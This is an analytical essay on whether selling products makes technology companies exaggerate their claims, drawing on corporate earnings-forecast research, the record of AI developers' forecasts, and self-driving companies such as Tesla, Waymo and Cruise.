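No one can directly observe how easily investors would detect a biased forecast, so Rogers and Stocken estimated how hard each company's earnings were to predict. They used signs of uncertainty such as disagreement among analysts, analysts' past errors and the width of the range managers forecast. Managers whose forecast turns out far too high can more plausibly blame bad luck if earnings swing widely than if they stay steady.

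Rogers and Stocken then examined two motives for misleading investors. Managers of companies close to bankruptcy want to sound optimistic so that shareholders don't replace them. Managers in concentrated industries, where a few firms dominate, have a reason to sound pessimistic because high profits attract new competitors. The study found both biases when earnings were hard to predict. The estimated effect was about nine times its standard error for companies close to bankruptcy and 3.3 times for those in concentrated industries. Researchers usually treat anything above two as unlikely to be chance.

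Honest mistakes could explain part of this. Managers of a failing company may sincerely believe in their rescue plan, and bad surprises probably hit weak companies harder. But there is no obvious reason for managers in concentrated industries to be sincerely too pessimistic. Their gloomy forecasts also make the Osborne effect more plausible, since they suggest that a commercial motive can push forecasts down. These managers, though, were probably trying to keep rivals out rather than to protect sales of a current product.

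Investors corrected for only some of the bias at first. They discounted good news roughly as much as they should have but took bad news at face value. Companies that forecast lower profits than analysts expected were still too optimistic on average, by about as much as those with good news. Share prices moved in the right direction over the next 30 trading days. A company may therefore understate a problem even when it sincerely admits to it.

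Stocken told the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton that managers manipulate forecasts less when they are more likely to be caught, but that market forces may not be enough to keep them honest. The threat of lawsuits seems to help. Rogers and Stocken cite research by Frankel, McNichols and Wilson that found no bias in forecasts by companies about to raise money, when the threat of litigation is severe. *The timing of insider trading and management forecast credibility* reports that executives also make more accurate and conservative forecasts before selling their own shares.

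These findings count against the assumption that firms always exaggerate to investors. But they concern public companies, whose results come out within months, while it may take a decade to show that a startup's promise about its technology was wrong. Most of the companies in Rogers and Stocken's sample were also large and established, so the study supports the idea that the risk of exposure restrains firms, but it doesn't test whether claims improve when a firm launches a product.

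### What the view predicts

If selling keeps claims honest, developers should exaggerate less at launch than during pre-sale, as customers receive the product and start checking the claims. The drop should be largest for claims customers can check quickly, such as whether a car can handle a roundabout or a chatbot can summarise a contract. It should be small or absent for accident rates and forecasts.

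People who think selling inflates claims and people who think it keeps them honest both expect the worst exaggeration where buyers can't measure the result, so finding it there wouldn't settle the dispute. They disagree about claims that buyers can measure, which the first group expects to become more exaggerated after the first sale. After a launch, a firm might also drop its inflated performance figures and talk up safety or next year's version instead. An analyst who counted all its claims together could miss this shift, so a fair test has to track each kind of claim separately.

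## The case that developers believe what they say and know more than outsiders

Developers may say roughly what they think whether or not they have customers, whereas both of the previous views assume that customers change what a firm says, for better or worse. Developers may also think highly of their technology because people who doubt it don't found such companies or apply to join them. Those who hold this view add that insiders have used systems nobody else has seen, so a listener who discounts everything they say loses information.

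### Who goes to work at an AI company

In early 2025, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work, was close. Most academics disagreed. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reports two explanations for the disagreement. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said that companies had made big investments that "have to pay off". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, suggested that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies betting on them.

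Suppose 100 researchers honestly estimate how long AGI will take, and their answers are spread evenly from 0 to 30 years, with an average of 15. If the 20 most optimistic join AI companies and the rest stay in academia, the average estimate is 3 years in industry and 18 in academia. That leaves a 15-year gap between the two groups, even though nobody lied or changed their estimate to sell a product. If 15 years is correct, the industry average is 12 years too short and the academic average is 3 years too long.

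Anthropic's history fits this account. Nolan (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity. Its founders could hardly have feared that without expecting AI to become extremely capable, and they expected it before they had a product. Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion, so its leaders have a very large sales incentive in addition to their old conviction.

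Researchers with little to sell have also been far too optimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Both were academics, though they needed research funding. The archive lists only predictions that failed or are still open, so we can't use it to judge how common such optimism was.

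### How 18 months of forecasts turned out

If developers know more than outsiders, their forecasts should be more accurate. In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he too had a position to defend.

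Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly alone in overestimating it, and they did so only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

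Several of the questions came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys scientists, economists, people in industry and skilled forecasters. Two were about scores on the benchmarks FrontierMath, which consists of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, which tests programming. Todd took part in the panel and was more optimistic than most on both.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
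|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
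| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The researchers' forecast about mathematics in a December 2024 survey was wrong by 28 years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

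Some rows are better evidence than others. Revenue shows that customers bought the products, but exaggeration could have increased it. The comparison between groups is also uneven, because panel members gave numbers in answer to fixed questions, whereas company leaders usually make predictions in their own words in interviews and essays. A range of six to 18 months is a loose summary of such statements.

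Even so, a listener in 2025 who distrusted the companies and relied on independent experts would have done worse. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that the vast majority of its forecasts fell "far short" of what lab leaders were warning about. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Less than a year later, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, found by its AI agents. By spring 2026, experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

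Insiders' private knowledge may explain part of their better record. Kapoor and Narayanan put insiders' lead at a few months at most, but a few months can matter a lot when progress is fast. FrontierMath scores rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months, or 6 points a month, so someone who saw models three months early would have been about 18 points ahead. That lead helps much more in forecasting the next quarter than in forecasting 2030.

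Developers also use their own tools more heavily than most customers do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. It also found a limit that outsiders might not have guessed, which is that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

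### What "90 percent of the code" meant

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He also expected it to write "essentially all of the code" within 12 months, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*. This is one of the most frequently cited failed forecasts by an AI leader, but Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to measure AI's share of it.

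The blogger jessicata, who grades AI predictions each year on the forum LessWrong, judged Amodei's forecast "False in the relevant sense" and rejected lines of code as a measure. One commenter replied that lines were a fairly natural measure and probably what Amodei had in mind. After checking the transcript, the commenter guessed that Amodei meant economically useful code. Another commenter linked to an evaluation that found the forecast false even for lines of code at Anthropic.

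These choices can greatly change the answer. If AI writes 90,000 lines of code at a company in a month and people write 10,000, AI has written 90% of the lines. If engineers then discard two-thirds of the AI's lines and keep all their own, AI has written 75% of the code the company uses. If the people's lines were the difficult ones and took half the programming effort, AI has done 50% of the work. The worldwide figure could be lower still.

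Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) complains that Amodei's forecast "quietly became 'at Anthropic'" when its deadline passed, and calls such predictions marketing. Narrowing a claim after its deadline does make the next one harder to trust, but it may not have made this forecast much easier to meet. As a commenter on jessicata's post pointed out, AI might write a larger share of code at companies doing routine work than at one building something new.

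By Todd's rule, something Amodei expected by September 2025 could arrive as late as September 2026 without being unusually late. Scoring forecasts only on whether they came true on time treats one that is three months late the same as one that never comes true.

Anthropic gave the US government a more detailed forecast in March 2025, saying it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical examination by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shortens this to AGI by early 2027, as does Intelligibberish. One of jessicata's commenters read it much more narrowly, as a claim that AI could do tasks that take a Nobel laureate hours, days or perhaps weeks, whereas prize-winning discoveries take years. Unless scorers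 agree on a reading before the deadline, they will probably disagree about the result.

### How the choice of questions changes the result

AI leaders do much worse on other scorecards than on Todd's. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions and counted only one as correct. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had each been wrong. The correct prediction came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about AI, who said an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

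Five predictions are a small sample, and the ledger deliberately picks the "loudest" ones, which tend to be extreme. Its grading can also be harsh. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. The ledger marked this wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is a good reason to reject Hinton's advice about training, but it doesn't measure whether software reads scans better than radiologists do.

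In jessicata's larger list, eight of the 11 graded predictions about 2025 were also too optimistic about the speed of progress. Only two of those eight came from heads of major AI developers, Musk and Amodei. The others came from researchers, bloggers and a startup founder. Jessicata acknowledges that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect rapid progress.

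Another reason optimists' mistakes show up first on scorecards is that their predicted dates arrive sooner. Someone who expects something by 2025 can be proved wrong in 2026, when a forecast of 2054 can be proved wrong only if the event has happened early. Todd was able to mark many pessimists wrong because AI progressed fast enough to settle their forecasts decades early.

That dependence on fast progress also weakens Todd's result. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last. It did, so anyone who was consistently optimistic now looks well informed. If it had stopped, company leaders might have ranked last. The questions in the table are therefore closer to one test of whether progress would stay fast than to six separate tests.

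Measuring AI at work instead of on benchmarks can lead to the opposite conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. A forecaster could therefore underestimate test scores and overestimate useful work at the same time. Naam took the internal figures from OpenAI and Google, so in this case the developers supplied information that made their technology look less impressive.

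Even when the questions are fixed, the method of averaging can change a forecast's score. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario of very rapid AI progress. Progress was 58–66% as fast as predicted when they averaged by category, but across individual predictions the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

People with nothing to gain from AI can also forecast badly. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the record of a prominent sceptic who called Meta "kind of a dying company" in 2024. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025. A commercial motive is a poor guide to who will be right, though Luu notes that AI sceptics often dismiss their opponents as self-interested liars.

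### Telling optimism from salesmanship

Nearly all the company leaders in Todd's comparison already had products on sale. Their record therefore shows how accurate sellers were, but not whether selling had made them more or less accurate. It also can't show whether they were sincere, because the error in a public forecast has two parts:

public forecast − outcome = (public forecast − private belief) + (private belief − outcome)

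Suppose a leader says that a capability is six months away and it takes 12. The error is entirely an honest mistake if the leader believed six months, and entirely exaggeration if the leader privately expected 12. Todd's method scores both cases the same. And if an independent expert had sincerely said 36 months, the exaggerating leader would still have been closer to the truth. Todd's findings are therefore much better evidence of insiders' greater knowledge than of their sincerity.

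A reader of Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) objected that company heads are "outrageously motivated" to give short timelines and compared them to tobacco executives discussing tobacco's safety. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, answers a similar charge by pointing out that many well-informed people, including some with impressive forecasting records, also expect very powerful AI soon.

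Daniel Kokotajlo published his forecast *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, and co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario after he left. According to Nardo's *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026), the technical predictions in the 2021 forecast held up, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. As of July 2026, progress was running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, so what the scenario put six months away would take about eight. That is within Todd's range of six to 18 months for company leaders. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had no AI product to sell, so company leaders could have made errors of this size without any sales incentive. The comparison is rough because *AI 2027* describes the outcome its authors thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast.

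The best evidence of what insiders privately believe is a survey by Anthropic. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the company's staff and American adults similar questions. 91% of staff, but only 39% of the public, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Most employees therefore seem to share the expectation of powerful AI that Anthropic's leaders express in public, whether or not it is exaggerated.

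Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the survey, adds that both groups had similar views of what AI could already do. Staff therefore seem enthusiastic more about the future than about the current product. But the 1,334 employees were answering their employer's poll, and they had no "don't know" option, which 12–21% of the public chose on some questions. A single survey also can't show whether employees were already optimistic when they joined Anthropic or became so through their experience there or their shares in the company.

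People who leave a company can speak more freely, but they don't agree with each other. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, was more sceptical than serving executives. He said "The models are amazing" but "They still need a lot of work" (Fortune, 2025). By contrast, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) describes a whistleblower who, like Amodei, thought something terrifying could happen within months. Departing staff aren't a random sample, since some leave because they disagree with their employer and some later start rival companies.

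Current employees sometimes take positions that could cost their employers money. More than 1,350 people at leading AI developers signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways to manage the speed of AI development (listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*). This suggests they sincerely expect rapid progress, though some critics see warnings of danger as another form of marketing.

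A better survey would need outside researchers to run it and guarantee anonymity. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggested that outsiders write questions for AI companies to ask their engineers about how much AI is speeding up research. Researchers could survey the same employees when they join, before and after a product launch, and after they leave. If companies simply attract optimists, new recruits should already be optimistic, and a launch shouldn't make them more so.

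Developers could also deposit dated private forecasts with an outside body, which would open them after those dates. If a company publicly predicted six months but its sealed forecast was 12, it exaggerated by six months. But this would catch only claims that the company didn't believe. If staff sincerely become more optimistic because their company has started selling, their sealed forecasts will become more optimistic too, and only a comparison with similar people at companies without a product could reveal the change.

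## Self-driving companies' claims before and after they began selling

Between 2012 and 2022, about 20 companies publicly forecast when self-driving cars would arrive. Most had investors to impress and engineers who believed in the work. Tesla also began selling self-driving capability to customers in October 2016, years before it existed. If selling itself changes claims, Tesla's claims should have changed after that date, and by more than its rivals' did over the same years.

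### What the companies were promising

SAE International, an association of engineers, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5.

| Level | What the car does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Controls either steering or speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Controls both steering and speed | Watches the road constantly |
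| 3 | Drives itself in limited conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself within set limits, such as one city in good weather | Nothing, inside those limits |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere a person could | Nothing |

FSD in customers' cars is Level 2, however much of the driving it does, because the driver has to supervise it. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, runs a Level 4 taxi service. A company whose Level 4 taxis operate only in a few suburbs can truthfully say it has a self-driving car, but customers may imagine a Level 5 car that works on any road.

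### Everyone missed

In *Building on the Past to Help Prepare the Workforce for the Future*, Agrawal, Schuster and colleagues collected forecasts about passenger cars from researchers and companies. They found the researchers' forecasts by searching four databases, which returned 2,421 articles and reports and yielded 67 forecasts from 43 sources. Companies had made too many forecasts for a search that thorough, so the team looked instead for news stories and press releases about the major developers from January 2010 to September 2022. They warn that this sample may be biased. It probably favours bold forecasts, since reporters have little reason to cover modest ones.

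The median company forecast put self-driving cars for private buyers 4.5 years away (20 forecasts) and ride-hailing or delivery services 3.5 years away (10 forecasts). The median in published research was about six years. The two groups weren't forecasting quite the same thing, so this difference doesn't necessarily show that companies exaggerate. Researchers' median for Level 4 cars was five years, close to the companies' figure. Their median for Level 5 was 13 years, and few companies explicitly forecast Level 5.

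Agrawal and colleagues write that no company's forecast of commercial availability had come true by September 2022. They mark 23 company forecasts as missed, but two of these had until the end of 2022, which leaves 21 clear misses, six by Tesla and 15 by other companies. Ford expected self-driving cars in some areas by 2020, and Nissan expected them in cities by the same year. BMW planned to start production by 2021, and Volvo promised self-driving on highways by then. Agrawal and colleagues also leave one forecast unmarked without explanation, a 2017 forecast by Renault-Nissan of self-driving taxis in cities by 2020.

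None of those four had sold the capability in advance. Optimism, fundraising or both were evidently enough to produce a missed date, so Tesla's missed dates alone are not evidence that selling affected its claims. The researchers, who had no cars to sell, also made forecasts of mass deployment that hadn't come true.

"Missed" also covers very different outcomes. Google forecast in 2012 that self-driving cars would be commercially available before 2017. Waymo arguably fulfilled that forecast almost four years late, when it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in one part of Arizona in October 2020.

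### Comparing Tesla with companies that hadn't pre-sold

The wait between a forecast and its predicted date is more informative than whether the forecast came true. Agrawal and colleagues didn't record which companies had taken customers' money, but Tesla is the only one that clearly charged buyers for self-driving software before delivering it. Its rivals sold cars, often with driver assistance, but didn't pre-sell self-driving software. Sorting the 36 company forecasts by whether the company had pre-sold the software gives the following median waits, in whole years.

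| | Earlier forecasts | Later forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla (before and after pre-sales began in October 2016) | 2 years (1 forecast) | 1 year (5 forecasts) |
| Other companies (up to 2016, and from 2017 on) | 5 years (11 forecasts) | 3 years (19 forecasts) |

After Tesla began pre-selling self-driving, the median wait it forecast fell by one year, compared with two years for companies that weren't pre-selling. These figures show no sign that pre-selling shortened Tesla's forecasts. The comparison is weak, though, because it includes only one Tesla forecast from before October 2016. Some rivals also shortened the wait by promising less automation. Several later forecasts from BMW, Honda and Mercedes-Benz were for Level 3, whereas in 2021 Tesla was still promising Level 5 by the end of the year.

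Tesla typically forecast the shortest wait of any company in the sample. If selling made no difference and each of about 20 companies were equally likely to be the most optimistic, the only one that pre-sold would have about a 5% chance of being so. But Tesla's forecast from before the pre-sale was already among the shortest, so this low probability shows that Tesla is unusual but not that selling caused its optimism.

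### How Musk's dates moved

Elon Musk has forecast self-driving so often that his statements can be followed by month. The table gives a selection.

| When | What Musk forecast | Longest wait implied |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Full autonomy in about three years | 36 months |
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | 24 months |
| June 2016 | Complete autonomy in less than two years | 24 months |
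| October 2016, as pre-sales began | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without a touch by the end of 2017 | 14 months |
| November 2018 | Full self-driving in 2019 | 13 months |
| January 2021 | A car that drives more reliably than a human by the end of 2021 | 11 months |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy in 2023 | 7 months |
| December 2026 | Unsupervised driving everywhere in 2027 | 13 months |

Musk was "99% confident" of the latest forecast, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*.

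The predicted waits got shorter after pre-sales began, but at first only because the target date was getting closer. In December 2015, before FSD went on sale, Musk's "two years" meant the end of 2017. Ten months later, with FSD on sale, he again named the end of 2017, but this time for a single demonstration drive, which is easier than complete autonomy. The start of sales therefore didn't bring the jump in optimism we would expect if a simple version of the case against sellers were right.

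The later forecasts are harder to explain as honest optimism. Between October 2016 and December 2026, Musk's date slipped from the end of 2017 to the end of 2027, so it was still about a year away. Someone who learned from each miss would have started to allow more time. Musk acknowledged the misses in July 2023, saying, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time."

Several rivals became more cautious. Steven Shladover, an engineer who has worked on transport technology for more than 50 years, writes in Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype* that by 2018 the heads of Waymo, General Motors, Ford and Aurora were starting to say that self-driving would arrive gradually, beginning in tightly restricted places. Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said that year that a car able to drive in any conditions without human help would never exist.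 Waymo began charging passengers in Arizona in the same year, so having something to sell didn't stop Krafcik from lowering expectations.

Chris Urmson, who worked on self-driving at Google and later ran Aurora, also scaled back his forecasts. In 2014 he predicted that self-driving would be everywhere by 2019, when his son would be old enough to drive. In 2019 he forecast that there might be thousands of self-driving vehicles on the road by 2024.

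The contrast between Ford and Tesla fits the idea that companies that pre-sell a product mislead mainly by failing to withdraw a promised date they no longer believe. Ford could abandon its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without refunding anyone for undelivered software, whereas Tesla had thousands of customers who had paid for Full Self-Driving (FSD) and were waiting for it.

Shladover instead argues that Tesla hadn't yet learned how hard the problem was, and says the same of some less mature start-ups that were still promising rapid deployment. If firms with no customers behaved like Tesla, inexperience or the need for investors may explain both. Tesla's product also made it harder for the company to scale back its claims. A taxi company can start in one suburb and still have a business, whereas Tesla had sold cars to people all over the country who expected to be driven wherever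 they lived.

### What Tesla told buyers

Tesla's statements about the present are better evidence of exaggeration than its missed dates. On October 19, 2016, Musk told a press conference that every car leaving the factory had the hardware for Level 5. Tesla's website made a similar claim until August 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025). Thomas LoSavio, a buyer who later sued, paid $3,000 for FSD in early 2017, on top of $5,000 for the Enhanced Autopilot package. He says Musk's promise of a cross-country drive led him to expect the software within a year or two.

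The hardware claim was a forecast stated in the present tense. Nobody can know whether a car's cameras and computer are good enough for driverless travel until software uses them to achieve it. Owners could therefore drive their cars every day for years without finding out whether the claim was true.

Tesla has since released two more generations of hardware. About eight years after the original claim, Musk told investors that Tesla would have to replace the third-generation computer for customers who had bought FSD, which he said would be "painful and difficult". More recently, he told shareholders that the chip in that computer has a hardware bug, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, which estimates that roughly 4 million cars are affected.

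In about October 2016, Tesla also began showing a video in which one of its cars appeared to drive itself. *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) reports that a Tesla engineer later testified to having helped stage the video with Musk's full knowledge, and that the car had crashed. The video was still on Tesla's website in August 2025. Unlike a missed date, a staged demonstration can't be an honest mistake about the future. But Tesla released the video as pre-sales opened, so it can't show that having customers made the company less truthful. Tesla may have wanted to win its first FSD customers, impress investors, or both.

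### What Tesla told regulators

Tesla claimed much less in its letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses self-driving cars in the state, than Musk did in public. In January 2021, Musk said he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human within the year. By March, Tesla had told the DMV that FSD was not capable of autonomous driving.

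The letters described the current software and Musk was talking about December, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other. But they gave very different impressions of how close Tesla was to self-driving, and the technology can't have changed much in two months.

Tesla benefited from sounding advanced to buyers, but it also had an interest in making modest claims to the DMV. California requires companies to report data on systems above Level 2. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, writes that Tesla still has safety drivers in its Bay Area taxis because it doesn't want to release that data. Tesla's letters accurately described what the cars could do, but they don't show when Tesla privately expected the cars to do more.

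From May 2021, Tesla's website described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV filed accusations against Tesla over its advertising in November 2023, and Tesla then added "(Supervised)" to FSD's name. After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative judge found the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days.

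The California DMV adopted the findings but softened the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend sales. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing, so neither suspension took effect, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

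Nearly five years passed between the first of these advertisements and Tesla's compliance, and no suspension interrupted Tesla's sales in California. The state got Tesla to make its product names more accurate after launch. People who think selling keeps claims honest would expect that improvement, but it didn't come from customers, who had been able to see for years that the software needed watching.

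### What buyers could do about it

Customers who pay in advance can in principle sue, but Tesla's buyers have found this difficult. In August 2025, District Judge Rita Lin allowed groups of California buyers to sue together over the hardware claim. She reasoned that because Tesla sells through its own website instead of dealers, almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on FSD would have read the description there. She didn't let them sue together over the promised cross-country drive, because they hadn't shown that enough people saw the promise. One of Musk's posts about the drive had drawn only about 300 responses.

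The Ninth Circuit appeals court threw out Lin's order on October 16, 2026. The judges said there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They didn't rule on whether Tesla had misled anyone. Tesla denies that it did, and the case continues. The buyers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to consider the question, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. In a *Class Action Complaint* (2026), another buyer, David Waller, wants to represent owners of older Teslas nationwide.

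Few people would hire a lawyer on their own over a $3,000 purchase, so if the ruling stands, breaking its promises will cost Tesla much less. Lin's order had already left out many buyers because, from May 2017, it covered only those who had opted out of Tesla's arbitration agreement.

Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected investors' suit over Tesla's marketing of self-driving, partly because the company had said the technology needed a "fully attentive driver".

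### What Tesla can do and what it now promises

Tesla launched its Robotaxi service in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. It now runs cars without a monitor in parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida. In January 2026, Musk said he expected the service to be in "dozens of major cities" by the end of the year.

Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors on October 21, 2026, that unsupervised driving would reach customers' own cars in the second quarter of 2027. Lambert points out that the plan was much more limited than what Tesla had originally sold. Owners would add their cars to the Robotaxi fleet, and the cars would drive themselves only where that fleet operates.

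Less than four weeks later, Musk wrote that trials with customers' cars might start in December, about half a year before Elluswamy's date. Schock (2026), in *Tesla*, notes that a small test could come before a wider launch, which would make both dates possible, but Tesla hasn't explained the difference. Both executives were describing the same product, to be sold by the same company, so selling can't explain why Musk was more optimistic, though their personal stakes might. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla turns to car rental platform Turo for Full Self-Driving test drives*, reports that FSD subscriptions are tied to Musk's pay package.

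Tesla's written terms are more careful than Musk's forecasts. In November 2026, it began taking orders for the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. Buyers pay a $1,000 non-refundable deposit towards the $29,990 price, plus $299 a month for the driving software. Potter reports in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* that Tesla told buyers the car is "Only available in supported service areas".

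Tesla was far more candid in this pre-sale than in 2016, when it promised buyers a car that would one day drive itself anywhere. Deliveries were due to start in December 2026, so the first buyers would discover within weeks any false claim about where the car works, whereas buyers in 2016 had to wait years. The difference supports the argument that firms exaggerate less when customers will soon find out, but Tesla had also just been through the DMV case and may have been following legal advice.

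Tesla's publicity about its taxis is less careful. In October 2026, Musk declared victory over Waymo after Tesla's taxis drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin in a single week. Nationwide, Waymo was driving seven times as many miles a week as Tesla, according to Lambert (2026) in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. In December, Tesla announced that its taxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, couldn't tell whether this included supervised miles. It may well have, since Tesla's unsupervised total in October was only about 3.3 million.

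### Waymo's crash data and Cruise's missing facts

Waymo also sells rides, but it publishes enough data for outsiders to challenge its safety claims. Rinehart quotes a late 2023 study that compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reported injury | 0.41 | 2.80 | 85% |
| Reported to the police | 2.1 | 4.68 | 55% |

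A reader who sees only the first row will think much more highly of Waymo than one who sees only the second. The first row also rests on very few crashes. Waymo had driven about 7 million miles without a driver by then, so 0.41 per million means about three crashes with injuries. Three crashes are consistent with a true rate of about 0.1 to 1.2 per million miles, which is 56% to 97% lower than the rate for human drivers.

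Outside researchers have criticised the human figures used in such comparisons. Many minor crashes go unreported, so the human crash rate has to include an estimate of them, and a high estimate makes Waymo look safer by comparison. The human average also includes drunk drivers. Alcohol is involved in about a third of American road deaths, so a self-driving car could beat the average without being safer than a sober, careful driver.

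Critics also point out that the data are too limited to support firm conclusions about deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so human drivers would average only two or three deaths over the 200 million miles Waymo has now driven. A few more or fewer deaths would therefore change the conclusion.

These objections are possible because Waymo, unlike Tesla, discloses its crashes and mileage. A firm with customers can still make claims that others can check. But Waymo's results are good, so its data can't show how the company would behave if they were bad.

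Cruise, GM's self-driving company, had to decide what to disclose after a serious crash involving one of its cars. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

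Cruise's first public account described the collision but left out the dragging. The company said it had shown officials the full video, while the DMV said it had seen only the part before the car moved again. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and bad judgement rather than a plan to deceive. But Cruise later admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The report, which Cruise was required to file after the crash, didn't mention the dragging.

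California regulators suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, partly because they thought the company had misrepresented what happened. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The risk of losing its business didn't make Cruise candid, even though the omission was likely to come out within weeks. This weakens the argument that launching a product keeps firms honest, at least about rare accidents, where the argument is already weakest. It is less clear that sales were to blame, because Cruise needed its permits to test its cars as well as to charge for rides. A company with no customers might have left out the same facts.

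### What would settle the question

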